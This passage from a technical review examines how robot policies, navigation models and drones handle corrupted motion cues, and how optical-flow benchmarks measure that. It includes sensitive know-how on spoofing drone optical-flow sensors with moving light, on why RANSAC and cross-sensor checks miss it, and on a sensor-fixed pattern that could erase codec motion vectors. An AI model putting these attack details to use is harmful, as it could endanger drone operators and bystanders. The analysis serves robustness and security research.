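OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest earlier model on average, reached 93.3% with new backgrounds and 88.7% with new light. LaMP beat it on both, with or without its motion forecast. The forecast added two points with new backgrounds and nothing under new light. It helped much more with a moved camera or a changed robot, where knowing the geometry of the scene is plausibly useful. Wang and colleagues present LaMP's robustness to light and background as a strength of their motion approach, but in their own comparison nearly all of that robustness comes from the rest of the model.

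Policies trained on videos of a real robot were tested in another simulator, SimplerEnv, where removing the motion forecast lowered average success from 79.2% to 56.3%. This could be evidence that motion helps policies handle the severe change in appearance from real to simulated images, but it could equally mean that the forecast makes the policy better at the tasks in general. Removing the forecast also lowered success by 18.5 points on the original LIBERO-Long tasks, where the scenes matched the training data.

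In further tests on a real arm with unfamiliar layouts, objects and table surfaces, such as a green mat in place of a wooden tabletop, LaMP scored 62.5%. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, scored 52.5%, and 3D FDP, a policy based on 3D flow that the LaMP researchers had to rebuild from its published description, scored 26.8%. These scores measure progress through the task, not complete successes. They also pool the three kinds of change, with only five trials per task for each, so the effect of a new table surface cannot be separated out. 3D FDP relies on flow more heavily than LaMP but scored by far the lowest, which casts some doubt on the idea that motion itself brings robustness.

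### When something moves the robot

Changes in lighting and background affect what the camera records. A slippery floor or a gust of wind instead changes how the robot moves, without impairing the camera. The image then changes in a way that can't be predicted from the robot's commands.

*ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) was an early benchmark that tested both visual and movement corruptions. Its simulated agents had to reach a given point or find a named kind of object, such as a television, in unfamiliar apartments. The seven visual corruptions included blur, low light and a cracked lens. The movement corruptions made the agent move or turn by the wrong amount, drift ten degrees to one side when told to go straight, or lose the ability to turn in one direction. A ten-degree drift shifts a 25-centimetre step sideways by only about four centimetres, but the error accumulates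 over many steps.

Some standard agents did much worse or failed under these conditions, especially when several problems occurred together. They collided more often and did not stop properly at the goal. A clean depth sensor reduced the drop in performance. Training on altered images and letting the agent adapt to its new surroundings also helped against the visual corruptions, but neither restored normal performance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used stationary goals, so an agent that had drifted could look again and retry.

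A moving goal leaves less room for error. *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) studied vision-language-action models that steer a robot to follow a person described in words. The robot has no arm, so the task is navigation rather than manipulation, but the models are of the same general kind as those used for manipulation. The study tested Uni-NaVid (7 billion parameters), LightNav-0 (4 billion) and OmTrackVLA (0.6 billion) on 2,102 episodes in the Habitat simulator.

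After each command, the simulator could move or turn the robot further. A "current" pushed it steadily in one direction, as a slope would. A "veer" turned it a little on every forward step, as a worn wheel would. A "gust" pushed it about at random, with an average of zero. At the highest severity, each displacement was 48% of a reference step of 18.7 centimetres or a reference turn of nine degrees. Two other disturbances rotated the robot until the person was up to 30 degrees out of view. One did this between two consecutive frames, and the other spread the same rotation over several. The table shows the share of its normal success that each model lost at the highest severity. For the two rotations, the figures cover only the episodes in which the rotation occurred.

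| Model | Undisturbed success | Current | Veer | Gust | Sudden rotation | Gradual rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 61.6% | 66% | 54% | 36% | 81% | 69% |
| LightNav-0 | 91.5% | 47% | 7% | 19% | 91% | 44% |
| OmTrackVLA | 78.0% | 59% | 80% | 33% | 95% | 90% |

Under the veer disturbance, LightNav-0 succeeded about 85% of the time and OmTrackVLA about 16%. A benchmark with only one of these disturbances would rank the models wrongly. Steady pushes did more harm than random ones of the same size because random pushes partly cancel out. The sudden rotation did the most harm to all three models.

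### Where the information gets lost

When a robot spins to the left, the whole scene shifts to the right in its view, so the spin is a good clue to where the person went. Zlotnikov and colleagues asked why the models do not use this clue. They replayed recorded runs and trained probes, which are simple statistical predictors, to recover the robot's motion from each model's internal activity.

In all three models, the visual features contained information about the motion, mostly in the relation between corresponding parts of consecutive frames. To save computation, Uni-NaVid and OmTrackVLA store each past frame as a 2×2 grid of cells and the current frame as an 8×8 grid. Reducing the previous frame to 2×2 removed at least half of the information the probes could recover about small pushes. LightNav-0 processes its two latest frames together at full detail and handled pushes best, though the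 researchers do not claim that this is the reason.

The direction of large rotations could still be read after the compression, both at the point where Uni-NaVid and LightNav-0 choose an action and in OmTrackVLA's planned turn. Yet after a sudden rotation, all three models turned back in the right direction only slightly more often than chance. They were physically able to turn back correctly, since a simple scripted controller with the same actions found the person again significantly more often when it was given the true direction than when it guessed.

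To test whether the models used the direction of rotation, the researchers also rendered each rotation as its mirror image and copied parts of the models' internal activity from the mirrored run into the original. In the set of scenes for which the paper's main text gives these figures, copying all the activity at the decision point carried over 73% to 100% of the mirror's effect on the turn. Copying only the component that encodes the direction of rotation carried over less than 3%. The turn depended mainly on where the person appeared in the image, and this cue is unavailable once the person has disappeared. The researchers tested only for a single linear component, so they could have missed a use of the direction that is spread out or nonlinear.

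The signal from small motions weakens during perception. Information about large motions reaches the decision stage but has almost no effect on the decision, and a better estimate of motion would not fix that.

Zlotnikov and colleagues made Uni-NaVid somewhat more robust by retraining it on data equal to 1.7% of its original training set, including episodes with rotations. Their most elaborate version kept the previous frame in full detail and had to write down its own motion and the side the person was on before choosing an action. Success after a gradual rotation rose by 21.5 points, and undisturbed success by 7.8. When the researchers swapped "left" and "right" in the written statements, the robot's first turn reversed in 68% to 84% of cases, so the statements were affecting its actions. None of the retrained versions improved significantly under a steady current, and the researchers trained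 each version only once.

Explicit motion vectors, as in HiF-VLA, would at least have preserved the small motions that the coarse grids lose, but it is unclear whether they would have helped these models. HiF-VLA includes no tests in which the robot is pushed, and none of the three person-following models takes motion vectors as input.

### What an adversary could add

None of these six studies used an optimised adversary, which would search for the most harmful changes. The researchers chose the lamps, backgrounds and pushes in advance or drew them at random. Zlotnikov and colleagues point out that their worst case is easy to cause on purpose, because a single well-timed bump can make a robot lose the person it is following. They also mention RobustVLA, a 2026 method that trains a vision-language-action model against worst-case deviations in its actions, but not in its perception of motion.

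HiF-VLA and Evo-World would present an attacker with different openings. Evo-World forecasts motion from the current image, so a pattern that never changes could distort the forecast. HiF-VLA measures motion between frames, and one might expect a constant pattern to cancel, as it does in a frame difference. In a codec it need not. A typical encoder looks for the shift d that makes the sum of absolute differences between a block and the earlier frame as small as possible. With a pattern p fixed to the sensor, the sum at the true shift is

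Σ |p(x) − p(x − d)|

because the scene matches and the pattern does not. At zero shift the pattern matches, and the sum is Σ |D|, the ordinary frame difference. If p is a random mixture of +4 and −4 grey levels, half the pixels at the true shift differ by 8, which makes an average of 4. In any block where the scene itself changes by less than 4 levels on average, standing still becomes the better match and the encoder reports no motion. A faint constant pattern could therefore erase slow or low-contrast movement from the vectors. Real encoders also count the bits that each vector costs, which shifts the threshold, and whether such missing vectors would make HiF-VLA drop a cup is an open question.

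## Drones that steer by optical flow

The robot policies with motion inputs also received the current camera image. A small drone hovering indoors has fewer backup sources of information. Satellite positioning rarely works indoors, and errors grow quickly when speed is calculated by adding up accelerometer readings. Many drones therefore use a downward-facing camera to measure their drift from the optical flow of the ground.

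### Holding position above the ground

Brighente, in *Drones Security and Privacy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Padua, describes the classic method. The Shi-Tomasi detector first picks out corners, and the Lucas-Kanade method then combines the brightness constancy equations of the pixels around each one:

A **v** = **b**, with the least-squares solution **v** = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ**b**

Each row of A holds the slopes I_x and I_y at one pixel, and **b** holds the values of −I_t. On a straight edge, the smaller eigenvalue of the 2 × 2 matrix AᵀA is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. Shi and Tomasi score corners by this eigenvalue, so their detector selects the windows where the motion is best determined.

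The software averages the displacements of all the corners. It assumes that the ground is still, so it treats the average shift as the drone's own drift and makes the drone fly back by the same amount.

Converting pixels into metres takes two more measurements. Let f be the camera's focal length in pixels, Z the height, v the sideways speed and ω the rate at which the drone tilts. Near the centre of the image, and with signs chosen so that the two effects add,

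flow = f v / Z + f ω

When a downward camera with a focal length of 400 pixels is 2 m above the ground, a drift of 0.5 m/s moves the ground in the image by 400 × 0.5 / 2 = 100 pixels a second. Tilting at 0.25 radians (14 degrees) a second moves it just as fast, by 400 × 0.25 = 100 pixels a second. A quadcopter has to tilt before it can move sideways, so it produces rotational flow every time it corrects its position. If it drifts to the right, it tilts to the left to stop, which swings the camera to the right and makes the ground move in the image as if the drone were drifting faster. Software that ignored this effect would tilt the drone further. A corrective tilt of 5 degrees shifts the ground by 35 pixels, the same as 17.5 cm of drift.

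A gyroscope measures ω, so the software can subtract the rotational part. *Optical Flow and IMU Fusion for Drone Horizontal Velocity Control* (Belfadel, Cain and colleagues, 2024) combines the two measurements in this way to obtain horizontal velocity. The software must still multiply the remaining flow by Z / f to get the speed. At a height of 4 m, 100 pixels a second would mean 1 m/s, instead of 0.5 m/s at 2 m. A 10% error in the height therefore gives a 10% error in the speed. The Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a consumer quadcopter, measures its height with an ultrasound sensor that reaches six metres, according to *Detecting and avoiding frontal obstacles from monocular camera* (2016).

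The method works with modest hardware. *Quadcopter Position Hold Function using Optical Flow in a Smartphone-based Flight Computer* (2025) describes a quadcopter that hovered about a metre above the ground for five minutes using a phone's back camera, which captured only 20 to 30 images a second. Outdoors, it stayed within a circle 96 cm across 95% of the time. In dim light, it flew satisfactorily as long as the camera could find features to track. Some drift is unavoidable because small errors in the estimated speed add up. At a height of 2 m, a constant error of one pixel a second moves the drone 30 cm a minute.

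### When the ground appears to move

Subtracting the rotation and scaling by the height does nothing to check the assumption that the ground is still. Suppose that a pattern of light covers the ground and moves at speed g. The software then computes

estimated speed = v − g

and steers until the estimate is zero, which happens when v = g. The drone travels along with the pattern while its software registers a perfect hover. Every component does its job, since the light really does move across the ground and the camera records it correctly. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) calls this type of attack in-band signal injection, because the adversary changes the physical quantity that the sensor is built to measure.

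Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, first used a simulation to test how far an attacker could mislead the Lucas-Kanade method. They then attacked two drones in flight, the AR.Drone 2.0 and a hobbyist ArduCopter with an APM 2.5 autopilot board. These flights provide closed-loop evidence, which is rare among physical attacks on motion estimates. The abstract calls the attack effective against both drones but does not quantify its success. *DoubleStar* (2021), a later paper on a competing attack, gives the 2016 attack's range as up to 3 metres when the drone is in loiter mode, which holds its position.

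The attack acts quickly because little processing separates the flow measurement from the motors. In *SoK*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) sorted the attacks in 71 papers by the quantity they falsify and how the false value affects the vehicle's actions. Most of the camera attacks they list create false objects or lanes, which first have to mislead the planning software. The only one that directly affects the control loop uses projected light to falsify a drone's velocity measurement.

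As a defence, Davidson and colleagues proposed replacing the plain average with RANSAC (random sample consensus). RANSAC computes a motion from a few randomly chosen features, counts how many other features agree with it, repeats this many times and keeps the motion with the most agreement. They also proposed a weighted version, which they call more robust, but the abstract gives no measured result for either.

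RANSAC reduces the error only while the real ground supplies the largest group of corners with consistent motion. If a moving pattern supplies that group, RANSAC makes the error larger than plain averaging would. Suppose a drone at a height of 2 m tracks 100 corners, 30 of them on a pattern that moves at 100 pixels a second and the other 70 on still ground. The average is 30 pixels a second, which the software would interpret as a drift of 0.15 m/s. RANSAC keeps the 70 corners that agree on zero and ignores the rest. If 60 corners lay on the pattern, the average would give a false drift of 0.3 m/s, but RANSAC would keep only the pattern's corners and report 0.5 m/s.

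Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, likewise object that existing defences assume an attacker can alter only part of the camera's view. They found no countermeasures against physical sensor attacks in the three most popular open-source autopilots, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. When they reported the attacks, some developers replied that suitable hardware and well-tuned filters would stop them, while others said that sensor makers were responsible for the problem.

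Kim and colleagues tested whether the developers' confidence was justified. They examined six types of sensor attack, including false images on the floor, in two versions: one at the strength demonstrated in earlier papers and one worst case. The worst case for floor images fills the entire view, which nobody had demonstrated in a real experiment. At first only six of the 12 attacks worked, but 11 worked after they identified the conditions each attack needs and tuned its intensity and timing. They then checked those conditions against 30,059 flight logs from real users and estimated that 57% of configurations were vulnerable on average. That average also covers attacks on satellite receivers, gyroscopes and compasses, so it is not an estimate of the share of drones that moving light could steer.

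The spare components on current drones offer little protection against false flow. In the setup Kim and colleagues describe, three filters run in parallel, each with its own gyroscope, and the software switches to another filter when the current one fits its sensor readings badly. But all three filters use the same optical flow and height sensors.

Unlike the 2016 flights, these experiments ran in simulation and started from sensor values that were already corrupted, so they test how current autopilot software handles a false flow reading. They don't show whether moving light would still cause a false reading on a current commercial drone, which depends on the drone's camera and on what else it uses to hold position.

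### Flying between trees

A forward-facing camera can use flow to find obstacles, since near things move faster across the image than distant ones. The same rotation problem returns in a harder form. For a point at depth Z and horizontal image position x (measured from the centre and divided by the focal length), with vertical position y, the horizontal flow is

ẋ = (−v_x + x v_z) / Z + x y ω_x − (1 + x²) ω_y + y ω_z

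Here v_x and v_z are the camera's sideways and forward speeds, and the ω terms are its rotation rates about the three axes. Only the first part, the translational flow, contains Z. The rotational flow is the same for a tree trunk and the sky behind it, and in a sharp turn it can be much larger than the difference in their translational flow.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous FPV Flight with Translational Optical Flow and Uncertainty Mask*, remove the rotational part of the flow before passing it to a neural network. Their software matches features between two successive frames, estimates the camera's rotation, and warps the earlier frame to cancel it. The flow network GMFlow then compares the aligned frames. They estimate the rotation from the images instead of a gyroscope so that it matches the flow exactly in time and orientation. The correction is exact only if the camera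 rotates without changing position. It must also be precise, because with a focal length of 400 pixels, an error of half a degree leaves 3.5 pixels of false flow.

A small error in the measured flow can hide an obstacle straight ahead. During forward flight, the flow radiates from one point in the image, the focus of expansion. It is zero at that point and small nearby, so the signal is weakest for objects directly in the drone's path. Suppose a drone takes 15 images a second and flies at 12 m/s towards a trunk 8 m away, which it will hit in two-thirds of a second. A spot on the trunk 20 pixels from the focus of expansion moves by 2 pixels per frame, while a spot at the same depth and 200 pixels away moves by 20.

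Deng and colleagues therefore give the network a second input, which they call an uncertainty mask. The software follows the flow from a pixel in one frame to the next, then follows the reverse flow back. It marks the pixel if the return path doesn't end at the starting point, within a set tolerance. The marked pixels cluster at the edges of objects, where the background comes into or goes out of view. The mask outlines obstacles, including those near the focus of expansion, rather than deleting unreliable regions as its name might suggest.

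The network learned to fly in a simulator that supplied exact flow, and it outputs a thrust and a desired attitude 15 times a second. The researchers removed the components one at a time in two simulated scenes, with 20 flights at each target speed. In an open field of cylindrical obstacles, the network with raw flow completed no flights at target speeds above 10 m/s. It flew slightly faster than the network with translational flow alone because it failed to slow down near obstacles. The translational-flow network succeeded more often but still failed at 12 m/s, repeatedly hitting a central pillar. Adding the mask gave the best results in both scenes.

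In real flights, the complete system reached 8.11 m/s indoors and 11.79 m/s in a forest. The previous best for a drone that avoids obstacles using optical flow from a single colour camera was 6 m/s. The system succeeded in 28 of 30 outdoor flights (93.3%), although with so few flights the true rate could plausibly be between 79% and 98%. The two failures followed a sudden change in the light, which violated brightness constancy and caused a large error in the estimated flow, so the closed-loop system failed without any adversary. The researchers did not fly the versions with raw flow or without the mask outdoors, so there is no real-world measure of how much each part helps. They report that GMFlow's output differs noticeably from the simulator's exact flow, especially in the translational part, and that the mask can amplify the errors because it depends on flow in both directions.

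The drone also relied on a laptop with a high-end graphics card, which received its images by radio, estimated the flow and returned the commands. At top speed the drone covered 79 cm between one image and the next, which left little room for transmission delays. Most of the computing goes into the flow network, the kind of component whose estimates Ranjan and colleagues corrupted with a small patch.

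### Flow without brightness

Optical flow can also be computed from distance measurements. In *Flow-Aided Flight Through Dynamic Clutters From Point To Motion*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) equipped a quadcopter with a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. They turned each scan into a coarse picture whose grey levels represent distance, and ran a ready-made flow network on successive pictures. A policy trained with PPO received this "point flow" and a map of the current distances. The pictures are so small that a computer on the drone could run the whole system 50 times a second.

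The researchers tested the policy with and without point flow in simulated scenes with 33 moving obstacles.

| Obstacle speed | Success with flow | Success without flow |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 m/s | 90% | 60% |
| Below 2 m/s | 80% | 50% |
| Below 3 m/s | 60% | 35% |

If each success rate comes from 20 flights, as in the paper's main comparison, the flow version succeeded in 46 of 60 flights and the other version in 29. The difference is more than three standard errors, so the benefit is very probably real. The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that flow matters more as the obstacles speed up. The gap in percentage points does not grow, and the ratio between the two rates changes too little to support the claim with so few flights.

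The advantage did not extend to static scenes. Among 44 static obstacles, the complete system succeeded in 60% of flights, while two earlier systems that track obstacles explicitly succeeded in 75% and 80%. Xu, Yan and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter among pedestrians, trees and thrown boxes. In a separate agility test among a few columns, the quadcopter reached 4.05 m/s. They give no success rate for the real flights.

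A passing cloud or a moving pattern on the floor should have little effect on point flow, because the LiDAR supplies its own light. But an obstacle that emerges at high speed from behind another could still hit the drone, and attackers have injected false laser returns into the LiDARs of cars.

### Checking flow against other sensors

Whether a second sensor would expose false motion depends on what it measures. In this example, the drone is again hovering 2 m above a pattern of light, which fills its downward view and makes it drift at a steady 0.5 m/s. The table shows what other sensors would register.

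| Second measurement | Reading during the false hover | Exposes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope | No rotation, as in a real hover | No |
| Downward height sensor | A constant 2 m | No |
| Second downward camera | The same moving pattern | No |
| Accelerometer | A short push at the start, then nothing | Only at the start |
| Satellite receiver | Steady movement | Yes, with good reception |
| Forward camera or LiDAR with walls or trees in view | Steady movement | Yes |

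Optical flow depends on a gyroscope and a height sensor, but neither helps to check it. A false height reading would also scale the false speed up or down.

If the optical flow jumps from zero to 100 pixels a second, it implies a violent acceleration that the accelerometer did not register, and software could reject the reading. A slow change is harder to catch, because an error of 0.3 degrees in the drone's estimate of its tilt looks like an acceleration of 0.05 m/s², which adds up to a velocity error of 0.5 m/s in ten seconds. After that, the accelerometer can no longer distinguish the false hover from a real one. SAVIOR, a system by Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, checks a vehicle's sensor data more broadly against physical invariants, which are relations that the laws of motion impose on the data. Such checks help when the reported motion is physically impossible, but steady drift can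 pass for hovering, because a drone dragged through still air at 0.5 m/s is subject to the same forces as one hovering in a 0.5 m/s breeze.

Checks within the video are weaker still. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists optical flow among the methods for detecting manipulated frames, alongside comparisons between cameras and LiDAR or depth sensors. Flow analysis may reveal an inserted frame, but it would not reveal moving light, which shifts smoothly from frame to frame. The forward and backward flow used by Deng and colleagues would also agree over most of the moving light, so their mask would mark little more than its outline.

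A drone that avoids obstacles can check its optical flow most directly with a depth sensor. If the flow shows a tree trunk approaching while the measured distance stays the same, one of the two is wrong. Deng and colleagues' drone has no depth sensor, but its gyroscope could at least check the rotation that the software estimates from the images, since moving scenery could bias that estimate but would not affect the gyroscope.

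## Optical flow under noise, weather and changes in the camera

Deng and colleagues' drone failed twice outdoors, both times after a sudden change in light. Two benchmarks measure how much common corruptions like this disturb optical flow. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) corrupts frames from an animated film, and *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (Yi, Shi and colleagues, 2024) corrupts real footage. Both measure errors in the estimated motion, but neither tests how a robot would act on the estimates.

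### Twenty corruptions of an animated film

Spring is a dataset of stereo video rendered from two virtual cameras side by side. Its test set has 2,000 frames, half from each camera. RobustSpring contains 20 corrupted copies of each frame, or 40,000 images in 20,000 stereo pairs (the paper's abstract counts 20,000 images). The corruptions cover colour changes, blur, noise, loss of quality (such as JPEG compression) and weather. Oei and colleagues set a single strength for each corruption using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. They aimed for about 0.7, or 0.2 for noise, because the measure reacts more strongly to noise than to blur.

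An object recognition benchmark can corrupt each image independently, but in an optical flow benchmark this can create false motion between frames. Frost stays on a lens from one frame to the next, so a frost pattern redrawn for every frame would flicker, unlike real frost. In a stereo pair, a change in brightness should affect both views equally, while frost should differ between the two lenses. A raindrop has a position in space, so it must appear at different places in the two views, and a near drop must cross the image faster than a distant one.

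Fog depends on distance too. RobustSpring mixes each pixel's value I with the brightness L of the sky:

I′ = a I + (1 − a) L, with a = 20^(−Z / V)

Z is the distance of the object and V is the visibility range. An object at the visibility range keeps 5% of its contrast, and one at a quarter of that range keeps 47%. A uniform grey veil would reduce the contrast of near and distant objects equally, although near objects usually produce the fastest flow. Sixteen of the 20 corruptions are consistent in at least one of these ways. The four kinds of noise are sampled anew for every image, as in a real sensor.

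### Stable and wrong

RobustSpring scores a network by how much its output changes when the frames are damaged:

R = (1/N) Σ |f_i(I) − f_i(I^c)|

Here f_i(I) is the flow vector at pixel i computed from the clean frames, f_i(I^c) is the vector computed from the corrupted frames, and N is the number of pixels. R is calculated like the end-point error, but with the network's own clean output in place of the true flow. It therefore measures how much the prediction shifts, and a low value means only that the output is stable.

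Suppose the true motion is 10 pixels to the right, and three imaginary networks estimate it with and without rain.

| Network | Clean output | Output in rain | Clean error | Error in rain | Shift R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 13 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Network B is useless but gets a perfect stability score, while Network C gets the worst score even though rain doesn't change its accuracy. Oei and colleagues accept this because they want to report accuracy and stability separately. Their measure also means they don't have to decide whether the true flow at a raindrop is that of the drop or of the wall behind it.

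The shift does limit the error. By the triangle inequality, a network with clean error E and shift R has an error between E − R and E + R on corrupted frames. Under defocus blur, for example, the output of the network SPyNet shifted by 0.57 pixels and that of RAFT by 1.03. But SPyNet's clean error was 4.16 pixels and RAFT's was 1.48, so SPyNet's error on the blurred frames was at least about 3.6 pixels and RAFT's at most about 2.5, which means RAFT was more accurate even though its output shifted more. Chanda and Kumar (2026) explain in *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow* that a later competition built on this benchmark uses the upper limit, E + R, as a stand-in for the unknown error.

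### Rain, noise and the value of accuracy

The table lists the nine flow networks from most to least accurate on clean frames, with results in pixels. The noise column gives the mean over the four kinds of noise.

| Network | Clean error | Average shift | Noise | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 2.96 | 1.64 | 16.73 | 8.54 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 | 3.62 | 5.42 | 19.99 | 4.69 |
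| FlowFormer | 0.72 | 3.77 | 6.28 | 11.13 | 7.92 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 4.03 | 3.84 | 33.00 | 5.30 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 2.98 | 4.69 | 8.60 | 3.60 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 7.01 | 1.55 | 63.71 | 39.79 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 5.64 | 6.83 | 42.41 | 7.16 |
| PWCNet | 2.29 | 7.25 | 2.92 | 40.18 | 39.73 |
| SPyNet | 4.16 | 4.29 | 2.24 | 18.20 | 12.08 |

Rain had the largest effect on average, while brightness, saturation and defocus blur had little. For every network except SPyNet, changing the brightness or saturation shifted the estimated flow by between 0.16 and 1.21 pixels. However, RobustSpring brightens both frames by the same amount, which preserves brightness constancy apart from clipping, so it does not test what happens when a lamp comes on between two frames.

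Rain and snow decide much of the ranking. FlowNet2 comes second to last on average, but without these two corruptions its average shift would be 2.04 pixels, close to SEA-RAFT's 1.89. Some of SEA-RAFT's lead may come from training on the same film. According to the paper's text, none of the networks was tuned on Spring, but its list of downloaded models includes a Spring-trained version of SEA-RAFT.

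Networks with lower clean error tended to have a smaller average shift (rank correlation 0.78), although Oei and colleagues call the relationship between accuracy and robustness weak and nonlinear. For noise alone the correlation was −0.12, so clean accuracy was not a useful guide to robustness. The researchers suggest that accurate networks depend on fine detail, which noise corrupts, but keep the errors caused by rain close to the drops instead of spreading them over the background.

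Those errors still spread well beyond the pixels that rain had altered. When Oei and colleagues left out every altered pixel, about 90% of the image, the scores changed by at most 5%, so a robot could not solve the problem by detecting the drops and ignoring the flow there.

RobustSpring also tested whether its results carry over to real footage, using the noisiest tenth of the frames in KITTI, a set of real driving scenes. No clean versions of these frames exist, so the paper compared each network's error on them with its error on the less noisy frames, and scaled the difference by the network's error on clean data. Networks that were relatively stable under RobustSpring's noise also did relatively well here, except that FlowFormer did better than expected.

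This is modest support. The noisiest tenth is 20 frames, and ten of them have consecutive file numbers, so they may show similar places that are difficult for reasons other than noise. The estimated noise in the 20 frames is between 2.4 and 3.5, presumably in grey levels, while RobustSpring's Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 29. The test also does not measure the effects of rain or snow.

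### When one frame differs from the next

Yi and colleagues built a benchmark that tests optical flow methods on corrupted KITTI driving scenes and first-person GoPro videos. The footage is real, but software generated nearly all the corruptions. The benchmark first appeared in 2024 under another title, and its latest version tests 33 variants of 17 flow methods on 24 corruptions at five strengths each. Seven of the corruptions disturb the relationship between frames, and these include over- or underexposing one frame of a pair, changing the snowflakes from frame to frame, and errors in the transmitted video.

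They use the same shift as RobustSpring and, where the true flow is known, also subtract the end-point error on clean frames from the error on corrupted frames. In the imaginary example above, this difference would be 3 for network A and 0 for B and C. It measures how much accuracy a network loses when the frames are corrupted, but a network that is just as inaccurate on clean frames also gets a good score, so the clean error has to be reported too.

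The exposure test is the most directly relevant to brightness constancy. Yi and colleagues brightened one or both frames of each KITTI pair and ran a version of RAFT that had never been trained on KITTI. Its error on the unaltered frames was 4.3 pixels, and the table shows how much the error increased with brightening.

| Brightness multiplied by | One frame | Both frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
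| 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 2.3 | 1.92 | 1.04 |
| 3.0 | 3.69 | 1.62 |
| 4.0 | 5.73 | 1.80 |

A small mismatch in brightness between frames hardly affected the network, although brightening one frame by a factor of 1.3 would change a still pixel of value 120 by about 38 levels, nearly four times the change caused by the moving edge at the start of the report. Darkening one frame by a factor of up to four also had little effect, increasing the error by an average of 0.05 pixels.

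Clipping probably explains the asymmetry. Multiplying the brightness by four raises every value above 63 to the maximum of 255, and the average value in this footage is a little over 100, so much of the brightened frame turns white. If only one frame loses its detail, RAFT has nothing to match the other frame's detail against. Darkening preserves most of the pattern, and RAFT evidently matches patterns across large changes in gain.

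Snow, less predictably, raised RAFT's error more when the flakes stayed fixed to the image than when they changed between frames. Independent flakes in each frame added 3.7 to 15.2 pixels of error, depending on the strength of the snow, while a single layer fixed in both frames added 19.9 to 27.6. Yi and colleagues suggest that a fixed layer persistently hides the same part of the view. The motionless flakes may also lead the network to estimate that the scene is still, which would fit the suggestion by Schmalfuss and colleagues about perturbations shared by both frames. The increase in error was roughly two to five times larger with fixed flakes, so benchmark results depend substantially on whether a corruption stays the same between frames.

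Across the benchmark, losing local detail did more harm than changing the overall look of the scene. To check this at similar image quality, Yi and colleagues compared the effects of JPEG compression and altered saturation on the same 33 pairs of frames. Compression shifted RAFT's output by 6.6 pixels more than altered saturation did (95% interval 4.3 to 9.3). A better network may not be enough when the detail is gone. *DA-Flow*, a 2026 method for estimating flow from degraded video, starts from the observation that severe degradation makes the correspondence between frames ambiguous.

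Better accuracy on clean frames could come with worse stability. After Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SEA-RAFT on 120 clean KITTI pairs, its clean error fell from 3.8 to 1.7 pixels, but its shift under snow rose from 14.0 to 43.6. The methods also ranked differently on different kinds of footage. Among the five methods they could compare directly, the rank correlation between the KITTI and GoPro results was 0.30, which is too uncertain with so few methods to establish any relationship.

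Simulated damage is also an imperfect substitute for real changes in lighting. In *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models*, Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026) took 250 pairs of photographs of still scenes in which only the lighting, shadows or glare changed. The true flow is zero everywhere, so any motion in the output is false. Across the real footage they tested, a model's accuracy under changing light and its accuracy on large movements were the best guides to its overall accuracy. Progress on the standard benchmarks Sintel, KITTI and Spring was a weak guide. They also found that improving a model's accuracy on large movements can make it less robust in nearly still scenes, which is a poor tradeoff for a hovering drone.

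### A robot arm in a darkened room

These benchmarks test what happens once an image has changed, but a camera with automatic exposure can cancel much of a change in light before the image reaches any software. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) measured this in a closed loop with an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm.

Cowling trained four policies to make a robot arm put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. All four learned from the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux, roughly the light of an office. Each policy made ten attempts at an average of 519 lux on one day and ten at 45 lux on the next, with the ball at the same ten positions. Two webcams, one fixed in front of the arm and one on its wrist, supplied ordinary colour images.

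| Policy | Successes, normal light | Successes, low light | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −10 (−45 to +29) |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | −10 (−42 to +24) |
| Diffusion Policy | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +10 (−28 to +45) |
| π0.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 (−36 to +36) |
| All four | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 | −2.5 (−23 to +19) |

The intervals for individual policies are too wide to compare the policies. For the average over all four, Cowling estimates a 2.4% probability that low light lowered success by 20 points or more, and a 19% probability that it lowered success by at least 10. Results from ten attempts are noisy. When one policy was accidentally tested again in similar light, it succeeded seven times in both runs, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about what chance would produce.

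The images the policies received in the low-light runs were only slightly darker, with mean brightness falling by 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. The cameras had probably compensated for the dim light, since both were set to automatic exposure and white balance when Cowling checked them after the runs. This is a strong inference, but there were no runs with the exposure locked to confirm it. The experiment therefore does not show that the policies can cope with dark images. Video2Act's lighting test also specified its conditions in lux, and how dark its images became would depend on the camera's settings.

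Cowling's policies take neither difference images nor optical flow as input, so any conclusion about such inputs is an inference. The brightness results suggest that a steady loss of light would not harm an agent using difference images either, but an image of normal average brightness can still provide a worse motion signal. A camera compensates for missing light by exposing for longer, which blurs moving edges, or by amplifying the signal, which also amplifies the noise. Cowling found no sign of added blur but could not assess the noise, because compression had removed most of it from the recorded video.

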